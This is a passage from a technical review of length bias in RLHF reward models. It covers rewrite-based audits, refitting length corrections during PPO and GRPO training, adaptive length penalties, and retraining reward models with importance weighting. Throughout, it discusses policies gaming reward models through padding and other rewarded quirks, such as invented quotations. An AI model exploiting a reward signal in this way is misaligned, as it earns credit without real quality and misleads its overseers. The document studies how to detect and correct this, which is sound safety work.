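Rewriting also creates its own variation in length, so it works even when the policy's answers are all about equally long. Suppose 100 responses each have a long and a short version, and the long versions average 140 more tokens and score 0.42 higher. A frozen coefficient of 0.004 subtracts 0.56 for the extra tokens, which leaves the long versions 0.14 lower after correction, so the coefficient is too large by 0.001 per token. If the score differences have an SD of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 / (140 × √100) = 0.00036, smaller than the one from 512 ordinary responses above. Reber and colleagues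 paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o, or about $1.20 per 512 reviews, though longer responses would cost more.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions. This is doubtful for length, because a model may add facts when asked for more words and drop them when asked for fewer. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language-model judge rated direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature but 7.97 when they removed one. Rewrites guided by evidence about the feature scored 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing, so better instructions removed most of the difference.

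Automatic filters can catch the worst failures. *DynaCF* (2026), which uses shortened answers to train reward models, discards a shortened answer if it shares too few words with the original. In structured domains such as mathematics, it also requires the shortened answer to keep every number. Where a checker can mark the answer, the developer can confirm that both versions are correct.

Even a perfect rewrite is in the rewriter's style instead of the policy's. Fein and colleagues found that reward models score text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles particular language models' styles. Comparing two rewrites cancels a constant bonus for style, but the reward model may still score the rewriter's padding differently from the policy's.

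Length rewrites also miss biases unrelated to length. To find these, a developer can change another feature while keeping length fixed. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that did this for the reward model in their GRPO runs. Of the 17 features tested, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong language-model judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes Evaluator Stress Tests, a framework that makes controlled changes to a policy's outputs during training. This is the closest published practice to repeating such a check throughout a run.

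### A small sample of new labels

None of the checks so far measures what people prefer. To measure this, a developer could adapt the design that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to produce 100 pairs for each of five features, including length and list formatting, and collected three human judgements per pair. They then compared the majority choice with the preferences of four reward models and three language-model judges.

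The target is the human preference rate, which need not be 50%. Across the models tested, the list-formatted version was preferred 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%. People liked lists too, so it would be misleading to compare both rates with 50% and conclude that lists are the far worse bias. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

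To test a correction during a run, people should compare the current policy's own responses. The developer can then fit

log-odds that A beats B = s × (corrected score gap) + k × (length gap)

If k is zero, length does not help predict people's choices once the corrected score is known. A positive k means the correction subtracts too much for length, and a negative k means it subtracts too little. When s is near 1 and choices are fairly even, the standard error of k is at least 2 / (typical length gap × √n), where n is the number of pairs. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, two random responses typically differ by 141 tokens. The standard error for 100 such pairs is then at least 0.0014, so a change of 0.002 in k would be hard to detect. Choosing pairs that differ by about 300 tokens lowers this minimum to 0.0007 with the same number of labels.

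Some of the response pairs that people label should be of equal length. If the reward model agrees with people less often on these pairs than it did at the start, the problem lies outside the length correction, and refitting the correction won't help. The labels may be biased too, because raters may themselves favour longer responses. Where a verifier exists, comparing the reward model's pass rate with the true solve rate takes less work.

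### Combining the readings

The table assumes that the correction was sound at the start and that the changes are larger than sampling error. Its rules follow from the arithmetic above, but nobody appears to have tested such rules in a real run. If the reward keeps rising while an independent test of quality doesn't improve, collecting labels is worthwhile whatever the other readings are.

| Responses outside the range | Slope within prompts | Corrected scores of long and short rewrites | Suggested action |
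|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Unchanged | Equal | Leave the correction |
| Many | Unchanged | Equal | Leave it, but check more often |
| Few or many | Changed | Different, in the same direction as the slope | Refit |
| Few or many | Changed | Equal | Collect labels: longer answers may have become better or worse, or another rewarded feature may now vary with length |
| Few or many | Unchanged | Different | Collect labels: a change in the length bonus and a change in quality may be cancelling out |
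| Few or many | Too noisy to read | Not yet tested | Run the rewrite test before deciding |

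## Does refitting the correction during training help?

Refitting the correction during training probably helps when the refit has some independent information about quality, and it can do harm when it has none. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of a frozen and a refitted length correction during PPO or GRPO. The closest experiment refitted a whole reward instead of a correction. Refitting did much better in one setting and made little difference in the others. The remaining evidence comes from arithmetic and from methods built for other purposes.

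### The procedure

1. Take the latest responses from the current policy, several to each prompt.
2. Take their raw scores from the reward model, before any correction.
3. Subtract each prompt's average length and average score, and fit the line or curve to what remains.
4. Replace the old coefficient with the new one, or average the two, and continue training.

None of these steps needs new labels, and PPO and GRPO already sample and score the responses. The fit takes little compute. Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single CPU and report that a few hundred responses are enough.

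Step 3 matters because a curve fitted to pooled responses can strengthen a length preference within prompts, as in the AlpacaEval results described earlier. Lamparth and colleagues found the same on school mathematics problems, where the correction left all four recent reward models with a stronger positive within-prompt correlation between score and length.

PPO needs one more adjustment because its critic has learned to predict the old corrected scores. If responses average 350 tokens, raising the coefficient by 0.001 lowers the average score by 0.35, so responses score below the critic's predictions on average until it adjusts. Subtracting the coefficient times (length − average length) avoids this by keeping the average score the same. GRPO doesn't have this problem because it compares each response with others in its group.

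The refits described in earlier sections happened outside training runs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* fits new lines for evaluation, and Li and colleagues refitted their offsets before training with a new length limit.

### The nearest controlled comparison

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a reward learned from demonstrations. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 of these, half for adults and half for children. For each audience, they trained a small classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's responses using eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from another language model, five measures of topic, and length. The reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response was a demonstration.

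The researchers compared freezing the classifiers after the initial fit with refitting them on each new batch. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the final policy to the original model. "Fine-tuned" means the policy had first learned to imitate the demonstrations.

| Starting policy | Length among the features? | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
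| Fine-tuned | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The large gap in the first row comes from length. Under the frozen reward, average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. With refitting, it rose only from 553 to 648. The frozen classifiers had positive weights on length and squared length, so they rewarded longer responses, by an amount that also depended on the other features. By the end of training, these classifiers ranked the policy's responses above the demonstrations more than 90% of the time. Fine-tuning alone had reached a win rate of 79.0%, so training on the frozen reward made the policy considerably worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

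When training started from the original model, the frozen reward caused no comparable growth in length. In a direct comparison, the refitted policy won 53.4% of the time, which is too close to 50% to count as a difference. A frozen length term therefore doesn't always fail, even with the same features, data and algorithm.

This is good evidence that a length term fitted at the start can become badly wrong and that refitting can stop the damage. It is weaker evidence for refitting a post-hoc correction, because the classifiers always had the demonstrations to compare against, and a correction fitted only to reward-model scores does not. If the policy's responses became much longer than the demonstrations, the next classifier could use length to tell them apart and penalise it.

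Leaving length out of the features also worked about as well as refitting. That option isn't available for an ordinary reward model, because the length preference is part of a neural network and can't simply be deleted. The researchers judged the policies trained without the length feature in a separate batch, so small differences between the rows mean little. The comparison also used one training seed per condition.

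Refitting doesn't guarantee protection either. Wiliński and colleagues cite a concurrent method, VARL, that also updates a classifier during training. When the classifier took whole stories as input, it used length as a shortcut and destabilised training. Training became more stable when the classifier took summarised features instead.

### Refitting in the two-bias example

The earlier example of two curved biases shows how refitting can work well for one reward model and badly for another. At β = 0.4, the ideal policy writes responses 25 tokens longer than the reference policy's average of 300. For now, we assume that each refit corrects only for the bias, not for quality.

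Suppose the developer lets the policy converge fully before each refit. With a coefficient of k, it settles at these changes in mean length:

bias A: 16,667 × (0.005 − k) tokens

bias B: 50,000 × (0.005 − k) tokens

The 0.005 is the slope of the raw score at 300 tokens, made up of 0.004 of bias and 0.001 of quality. The refit then sets k to the slope of the bias at the new mean length:

bias A: k = 0.004 − 0.00002 × change in length

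bias B: k = 0.004 + 0.00002 × change in length

| Round | A: coefficient | A: change in length | B: coefficient | B: change in length | B, averaged: coefficient | B, averaged: change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0040 | +17 | 0.0040 | +50 | 0.0040 | +50 |
| 2 | 0.0037 | +22 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0045 | +25 |
| 3 | 0.0036 | +24 | 0.0040 | +50 | 0.0045 | +25 |
| 4 | 0.0035 | +25 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0045 | +25 |

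With bias A, refitting settles at the right answer within a few rounds, but with bias B it never settles. The original coefficient of 0.004 is too small, so the policy moves to 350 tokens, where each extra token adds a larger bonus. The refit raises the coefficient to 0.005, which cancels the reward's whole slope at 300 tokens, including the part due to quality, and the policy returns to where it started. The next refit restores 0.004, and the cycle repeats.

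Averaging the old and new coefficients breaks the cycle. After the first round, the average of 0.004 and 0.005 is 0.0045, which is exactly right for a policy at 325 tokens, so the coefficient and the length stop changing. Equal weights happen to work perfectly at β = 0.4. At β = 0.3, refitting without averaging sends the length change from +100 to −100 to +300, while averaging brings it to the ideal +33 after a few shrinking swings. At β = 0.25, equal weights fail too, and the swings shrink only if the new coefficient gets less than 40% of the weight.

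Refitting only after the policy has fully converged is the worst case. If the policy covers only a fifth of the distance to its new optimum between refits, the change in length with bias B rises through 10, 16, 20 and 22 towards 25 without any averaging. Frequent refits with small policy updates are therefore safer than rare refits after long training. Wiliński and colleagues refitted at every batch after a short warm-up and saw no instability, which fits this reasoning, although they didn't try a slower schedule.

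Frequent refits make sampling noise a bigger problem. The standard error from 512 responses of varied length was 0.00044 in the earlier calculation. With bias B, an error of that size moves the policy's optimum by 22 tokens, nearly as much as the whole ideal change. Keeping a running average that gives each new estimate a weight of 10% cuts the standard error to about 0.0001, if the true value is stable. However, the average responds more slowly when the true value changes, taking about seven refits to cover half the distance to the new value.

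A refitted line corrects the average length but not the spread of lengths. With bias B, the curvature that the line misses still rewards very short and very long responses, so at the optimum the standard deviation of length grows from 100 to 141 tokens. With bias A, it shrinks to 82. Refitting a curve instead of a line would correct this, given enough very short and very long responses.

### A refit also removes useful length

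The refits so far have assumed that we know which part of the slope is bias. In practice, a regression on scores alone can't separate bias from real quality, so a refit without labels also subtracts the 0.001 per token of real quality. Longer answers then bring no gain, and the policy stays at 300 tokens with either bias, although the ideal is 325. This is the most serious objection to refitting without labels.

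A frozen regression mistakes quality for length bias once, while refitting repeats the mistake as the policy changes. Suppose the policy learns to put better material into its longer answers, and the quality gain rises from 0.001 to 0.002 per token. A coefficient frozen at 0.005 would leave 0.001 per token of credit for the improvement, but a refit would raise the coefficient to 0.006 and remove that credit. If the bias had grown by 0.001 instead, the same refit would have been correct, and the scores would look the same in both cases.

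Length is useful often enough to matter when refitting a correction. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared reasoning models trained with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. If the same holds within a single run, refitting the correction would remove credit for necessary reasoning when the policy writes too little, and a deserved penalty when it writes too much.

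The table shows the change in length under each of four remedies in the example, after enough refits for the length to settle. The ideal is +25 tokens in both columns.

| Refit | Bias A | Bias B |
|---|---|---|
| On scores alone | 0 | 0 |
| With damped updates | 0 | 0 |
| With half the sample from the reference policy | 0 | 0 |
| With 80% of the fitted coefficient subtracted | +23 | +28 |
| With 90% of the fitted coefficient subtracted | +12 | +13 |
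| Within groups of equal quality | +25 | +25 |

Damping controls swings and noise, but the policy still ends up with no credit for useful length.

Keeping reference responses in the fit doesn't help here, because longer answers are better in that sample too. It helps when the link between length and quality is new, since the old responses then dilute it. It also makes the correction track the bias more slowly. Even if the fit could exclude quality, the result with a half-and-half sample would settle at +19 tokens for A and +29 for B. Wiliński and colleagues combined this remedy with damping. They gave the initial data half the weight in every refit and split the rest over the last 30 steps, with older batches counting for less. If the weights fell by a tenth per step, the newest batch had about 5% of the total. They didn't test other settings, so it's unclear how much either choice contributed.

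Partial correction needs no extra resources and works well if the developer picks the right fraction. Here 80% is right at the start because a fifth of the slope reflects quality, but the developer can't tell that from the scores. The right fraction can also change during training. If the policy starts padding and the reward model penalises it just enough to cancel the quality gain, the slope falls to 0.004, all of which is bias. An 80% correction then leaves a reward of 0.0008 per token for padding.

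Fitting the correction within groups of equal quality addresses the problem directly, as Li and colleagues did by separating correct from incorrect answers. This requires a verifier or new labels, and without a verifier, ten refits at 512 labels each would take 5,120 labels. Separating answers this way also treats all correct answers as equally good, which is reasonable for arithmetic but not for essays. Another option is to estimate the coefficient from the double rewrites described earlier, which hold content roughly fixed without labels, though nobody seems to have tried this in a training loop.

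*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) shows how mixing correct and incorrect answers distorts a related calculation. When only correct answers carry a length penalty, GRPO's use of the group mean amounts to comparing each correct answer's length with the average correct length multiplied by the share of answers that are correct. If two of eight answers are correct and they average 4,000 tokens, the comparison length is 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens then counts as 2,000 tokens too long, even though it is shorter than the average correct answer. The distortion is worst early in training, when few answers are correct.

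### Updating the bias estimate while the reward model trains

Zhao and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) repeatedly update a bias estimate while training the reward model, rather than during reinforcement learning. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model and fits the small network described earlier, which predicts the score from length. It then alternates between training the network for eight steps on the current length bias and training the reward model for eight steps on human preferences. The reward model's training also reduces the correlation between its scores and the network's predictions.

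FiMi-RM made accuracy more even between cases where people preferred the longer response and cases where they preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B was 81% accurate in the first case and 57% in the second, while FiMi-RM was 74% and 66% accurate. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. After DPO with FiMi-RM, the length-controlled win rate was 62.2%, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary reward model and 57.7% for a fixed length penalty. Responses averaged 174 tokens instead of 254.

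These results suggest that a bias estimate can follow a changing reward model without breaking the training. They don't show that the alternation is necessary, because Zhao and colleagues didn't compare it with a single fit. They also don't show what happens when the policy changes. The reward model was trained on a fixed set of about 30,000 comparisons, and the researchers tested it with DPO and best-of-n, avoiding PPO because it needs a lot of compute and is sensitive to settings. The human preferences also trained the reward model to keep rewarding length where it was useful, a signal that a post-hoc refit lacks.

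### Adaptive length penalties

Several methods update a length coefficient during online reinforcement learning. Most are designed to shorten reasoning models' outputs, so they show that such updates are workable, but not that the updates estimate a bias correctly.

The simplest rule adjusts the correction in proportion to the scale of the scores. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) includes a PPO baseline that adds (1 − length/N) × σ to the score, where σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in each batch. The paper sets N to 250 for dialogue, so when σ is 1, each additional token lowers the score by 0.004. If σ rises to 1.5, each token lowers it by 0.006. But σ can also rise because the responses differ more in quality, and then the penalty grows even though the length bias hasn't changed.

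ALP, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues tested, uses accuracy instead. It subtracts

strength × length × max(share of correct answers, 1/group size)

from the reward for correctness. The penalty is four times as large when all eight answers to a prompt are correct as when two are. The overall strength stays fixed, and it still needed tuning. On one set of competition problems, the best setting for a 4-billion-parameter model reached 24.7% accuracy with about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training without a penalty did as well as the best setting or slightly better.

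Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, recompute both a target length and a coefficient for every group. If lengths follow a normal distribution among all answers and among correct ones, the length with the highest chance of being correct is

(σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for all answers, and μ₂ and σ₂ those for correct answers. The formula requires correct answers to vary less in length. If all answers average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and correct ones average 3,800 with a standard deviation of 800, the target is about 3,440 tokens.

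The method penalises only correct answers that are longer than the target, and uses the largest coefficient that keeps every correct answer's reward at or above the group's average. Suppose one of four answers is wrong and the correct ones exceed the target by 0, 400 and 800 tokens. The coefficient is then 0.0005 per token, and the correct answers receive rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The wrong answer receives 0, so the average is 0.6 and training neither encourages nor discourages the longest correct answer.

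This formula sets the coefficient to zero when every answer is correct, which is when ALP's penalty is largest. Hu and colleagues report up to 52.6% fewer tokens with improved accuracy, so opposite update rules can both shorten answers. Shorter answers are therefore poor evidence that a rule has found the right coefficient for removing a bias.

Recomputing a length threshold at every step can also make responses steadily shorter. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to judge code and penalized high-scoring responses that were long compared with the best in their group. When the penalty was always on, median length fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and one measure of task success fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. This is probably because the threshold falls as the responses get shorter, so some responses always count as too long. Applying the penalty only in phases shortened responses and avoided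 a late decline in reward that occurred without it.

Frequent updates may be unnecessary if the length term already adapts to the group. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* chooses the strength of its penalty once, in a short calibration phase at the start of GRPO, by testing whether a response with the group's highest reward and average length would keep a non-negative advantage. The chosen strength passed this test almost every time throughout training. The penalty therefore didn't start discouraging good responses of ordinary length, but this doesn't show that a bias estimate would have stayed accurate.

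*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) has the most useful idea for a length correction, which is to raise the penalty while accuracy stays above a fixed reference, usually the model's accuracy before any shortening, and lower it when accuracy falls below that reference. If the penalty starts to remove useful reasoning, the drop in accuracy lowers it, whereas a label-free refit would have no such signal. A developer using a preference reward model could replace accuracy with a small, regularly collected set of human comparisons, and raise the penalty only while people still like the policy's answers as much as before.

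## Does retraining the reward model work better than refitting the correction?

There is no evidence that retraining the reward model reduces length bias better than refitting the correction. No study seems to have compared the two in the same run, and most work on retraining doesn't report response length. Retraining can fix errors that a length correction can't, and it raised win rates in several experiments. In the best-documented case, though, most of the gain may have come from a change to the KL penalty, which a developer can make without retraining the reward model.

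A length correction subtracts the same amount from two responses of equal length, so it can never change which of them scores higher. Retraining the reward model might therefore fix errors that refitting the correction can't, such as scoring a confident wrong answer above a cautious right answer of the same length.

Retraining also requires more than refitting does. A developer can correct any reward model whose scores they can see, including one that somebody else trained, but to retrain it they need its parameters, a set of preference comparisons and GPU time. They then have to refit any length correction, because each reward model has its own bias function. For example, if retraining multiplied all the scores by 1.5, a coefficient of 0.004 per token would have to become 0.006. Retraining also can't remove a bias that is in the comparisons. If raters overvalue length, the new reward model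 will learn to overvalue it too.

### Why more comparisons from the old policy don't help

The main theoretical argument for retraining comes from *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025). Suppose the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. Training it on the reference policy's responses then finds the parameters that make the best compromise on those responses. The current policy writes different responses, for which other parameters would usually be a better compromise. By definition,

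loss of the old best parameters on current responses ≥ loss of the new best parameters on current responses

Collecting more comparisons from the reference policy brings the estimate closer to the old best parameters, not the new ones. The estimate is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning it doesn't converge to the right answer even with unlimited data. The policy updates calculated from it are generally inconsistent too.

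Fitting a straight line to a curved bias is a simple example of this. A line fitted to responses of around 300 tokens is wrong at 400 tokens, no matter how many 300-token responses go into the fit. The exception is again a reward model that could represent human preferences exactly. The same parameters would then be best for every policy and could be found with unlimited data.

The inequality doesn't show how large the loss is. In the paper's toy example it is large by design, because a network with four hidden units has to approximate a bumpy reward over a two-dimensional space. The network's accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and ordinary PPO stagnated. Retraining after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds. Language-model reward models have far more capacity, so the toy example is a poor guide to how much they lose.

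### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses. To avoid that cost, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. This is importance weighting. For a comparison of responses A and B, the weight is

(current probability of A × current probability of B) / (reference probability of A × reference probability of B)

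If the current policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write A and three times as likely to write B, the comparison gets a weight of six. If it is half as likely to write each, the weight is one quarter. With enough data, the weighted loss on old responses equals the ordinary loss on new ones. The method requires the probability of each response under the policy that wrote it, which a developer may not have for a public dataset.

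The paper proves a bound on how far the weighted estimate can fall short. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

4W × complexity + W × C × √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and W is the largest weight. The complexity term (the Rademacher complexity) measures how easily this kind of reward model can fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows. So the weighted estimate converges to the right parameters, but both terms grow in proportion to W. The paper's main experiments used 278,496 comparisons. If C is 1 and δ is 0.05, the second term is 0.005 when all the weights are 1 and 0.5 when the largest weight is 100. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69, so the bound guarantees very little when the largest weight is 100.

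The effective sample size is a more practical measure of how much information is lost through weighting. It is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. As a fraction of the actual sample size, it equals the square of the average weight divided by the average of the squared weights.

Suppose a feature of the responses is normally distributed and training moves its mean by d standard deviations. A response x standard deviations above the old mean has weight e^(dx − d²/2). Over the old responses, these weights average 1 and their squares average e^(d²), so the usable share is e^(−d²). A comparison contains two independently sampled responses, so its weight is the product of their weights, and the usable share of comparisons is e^(−2d²).

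| Shift in standard deviations | Usable share of single responses | Usable share of comparisons | Effective number out of 278,496 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% | 169,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 37,700 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.03% | 93 |

In the running example, a rise in mean length from 300 to 400 tokens is a shift of one standard deviation, or a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats. Policies in the paper's summarisation runs moved by tens of nats. By the same formula, a shift of 20 nats leaves essentially no usable data.

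The average squared weight equals 1 plus the chi-square divergence, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses to measure how far a policy has moved from the reward model's training data. The paper separates the shift in responses from the shift in prompts. If developers train on prompts that differ from those the raters saw, the usable share falls further.

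Refitting a correction avoids this loss. The reward model can score new responses immediately, so all 512 responses sampled from the current policy count in full, however far the policy has moved. Retraining requires labels for which response is better, and the current policy's responses don't come with them.

### The training loop and its results

Retraining after every policy update would take far too long, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama work in rounds:

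1. Train a reward model on the labelled comparisons, all with equal weight in the first round.
2. Train the policy with PPO for 100,000 samples, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that began the round.
3. Calculate new weights for the old comparisons under the latest policy, and retrain the reward model with them.
4. Reset PPO's value function (the critic) and the optimiser, and return to step 2.

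A large reward model served as the gold reward model, labelling the comparisons and judging the final policies against reference answers. Each result in the table except the first row comes from a single seed. "Two rounds" means that the reward model was retrained once.

| Task and policy | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
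| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO) | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7, 2.9 and 1.7 points. The gains on summaries are large and appear in every model, but the gains on chat are only three or four points. In a longer summarisation run, the win rate was 71.7% after three rounds, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so the benefit was levelling off. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three.

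Retraining the reward model added a modest amount of computing time. On eight GPUs, the three-round run took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO. Each retraining took 52 minutes, ten of them to calculate the weights. Refitting a correction is still far faster, taking seconds on a CPU.

The researchers tried retraining intervals from 10,000 to 100,000 samples, and longer intervals reached a higher gold score, both at the end of training and at a given KL divergence. They suggest this is because the value function was reset each round, and its error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 samples. With an interval of 10,000, PPO would never have had an accurate value function. They add that short intervals could still be useful when the total number of updates is small.

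This is the opposite of the advice for refitting, where frequent small refits were safer in the example with two biases. If the value function is the reason, the two pieces of advice don't conflict, because refitting the correction doesn't require resetting the value function.

### How much of the gain comes from retraining?

The rounds change the reward model, the value function, and the KL penalty's reference policy all at once. A one-seed ablation on Pythia 1B summaries kept the first reward model and tested the other two changes.

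| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two rounds, and for about two-thirds of the gain in three. That leaves 1.1 points for two rounds and 4.2 for three. The standard deviations between seeds in the main experiment were around two or three points, so the 1.1 points could easily be noise.

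The weights were also almost equal, because the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001 to keep the variance down. If the current policy is about 10⁴³ times more likely than the reference policy to produce a pair, the logarithm of the original weight is 100, but the flattened weight is only 1.1. The researchers also replaced the reference probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% reference and 10% current, which limits the weight to 10 before flattening and 1.002 after. Weights can still fall below 1, but a pair with a log-ratio of −100 keeps a weight of 0.90.

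Flattening the weights by raising them to the power 0.001 fits the reward model for a distribution a thousandth of the way from the reference policy to the current one. If lengths are normally distributed and training has moved their mean from 300 to 400 tokens, the flattened weights fit the reward model for a mean of 300.1 tokens. The paper compares its exponent to taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios in a 106-token response, but that would need an exponent of about 0.009.

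Stronger weights made no consistent difference. With two rounds and no mixture in the denominator, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. A log-ratio of 100 becomes a factor of 1.1 at an exponent of 0.001 and a factor of 20 at 0.03. If the gain came from matching the current policy, we would expect the win rate to show some trend as the exponent increased, unless the benefit and the loss of effective data happened to cancel.

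The published ablations don't include a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so we can't rule out that any second reward model would have helped. A second model might make slightly different mistakes, so the policy would lose what it gained by exploiting the first.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the moving reference with the reward model frozen throughout. On the same summarisation task, with GRPO instead of PPO, moving the reference raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gain for Pythia 1B was larger than in the earlier paper. The gain for Pythia 2.8B was 8 points, compared with 28 in the earlier paper, but plain GRPO had done much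 better than plain PPO, and the two methods reached similar final win rates. For Qwen 1.5B, the win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%, whereas the full method with retraining had raised it by nine points. Retraining may have made a difference for that model, though the two experiments used different algorithms. On chat data, moving the reference changed the win rate by less than a point for two Qwen models and lowered it from 52.8% to 49.2% for a third.

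It is also unclear why moving the reference helps. In theory it is equivalent to a weaker KL penalty. The best policy after one round is the reference policy multiplied by e^(R/β). A second round that uses this policy as the reference multiplies by the same factor again, which gives e^(2R/β), the solution for half the penalty. Yet lowering β did not match the result in either paper. The 2026 paper proposes that long training in each round moves the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward, and that reward models are more accurate there. In a Pythia 1B run, the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses did fall late in each round. So a frozen reward model can become more accurate during training because the policy has moved to responses that are easier to judge.

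The same paper then penalises steep gradients directly. With this penalty, the 3-billion-parameter chat model reached a 59.2% win rate, higher than with either the KL penalty or the moving reference. The penalty probably wouldn't remove a length bonus, because a bonus of 0.001 per token rises slowly over hundreds of tokens and creates no sharp peak. The authors also warn that their method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong.

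### A moving reference can preserve old errors

The exact solution also shows a drawback of moving the KL reference. If round one uses reward model R₁ and round two uses R₂, the best policy at the end is

reference policy × e^((R₁ + R₂)/β)

rescaled as before. Any bias in the first reward model is still there in full. Suppose R₁ gives each token an undeserved 0.001 and β is 0.4. With lengths that have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, mean length rises from 300 to 325. If R₂ has no length bias at all, round two has no reason to lengthen responses, but it also has no reason to shorten them, because the KL penalty now measures distance from the 325-token policy. If the penalty still measured distance from the original policy, mean length would go back to 300.

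A refitted correction has the same problem when the reference changes. Retraining the reward model or refitting the correction changes the rewards the policy receives from then on. Undoing what the policy has already learned requires either penalizing it for differing from an earlier policy or restarting training.

### Retraining without new labels

Several methods try to learn from the current policy's responses without asking anyone which responses are better, so they have to get those preferences from another source.

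One way to get new preference labels for retraining is to use agreement among sampled answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama reimplemented RLP-SPG, which samples ten answers to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has enough members, one of its answers becomes the preferred response and an answer from another group becomes the rejected one. These labels don't depend on the reward model's scores, so they don't carry over its length bonus, but the most common answer isn't always the best. Their version did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons. In one of these, on Pythia 1B summaries, it scored 57.1% against PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied widely between seeds.

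Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, start from the observation that a reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt move closer together as PPO continues. Their method keeps the original comparisons but changes how the reward model learns from them:

1. Score several current responses to each prompt and measure how far apart the scores are.
2. Temporarily adjust the reward model's parameters to spread those scores out.
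3. Calculate the usual preference loss on old comparisons with the adjusted parameters.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original parameters.

Roughly, this gives more influence to old comparisons that also help separate the new responses. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy for several rounds. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model 39%, 62%, 73% and 67% of the time in rounds one to four. The preference rate also peaked in round three for harmlessness, but for summaries it peaked in round four, at 78%. People's judgements followed much the same pattern. In its best round, the helpfulness policy beat an ordinary PPO policy 65% of the time, lost 5% and tied the rest.

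The later declines show that the method doesn't prevent overoptimisation indefinitely. Its premise is also doubtful for a length-biased reward model. Scores may move closer together because the policy's responses have become more alike. If two equally good responses differ only in length, the spreading step widens the gap between their scores, which strengthens the bonus for length. The old comparisons counteract this only to the extent that they contain evidence against that bonus.

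Newer methods update the reward model alongside the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, which feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model. After each policy update, R2M trains a small part of the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. A second objective widens the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt.

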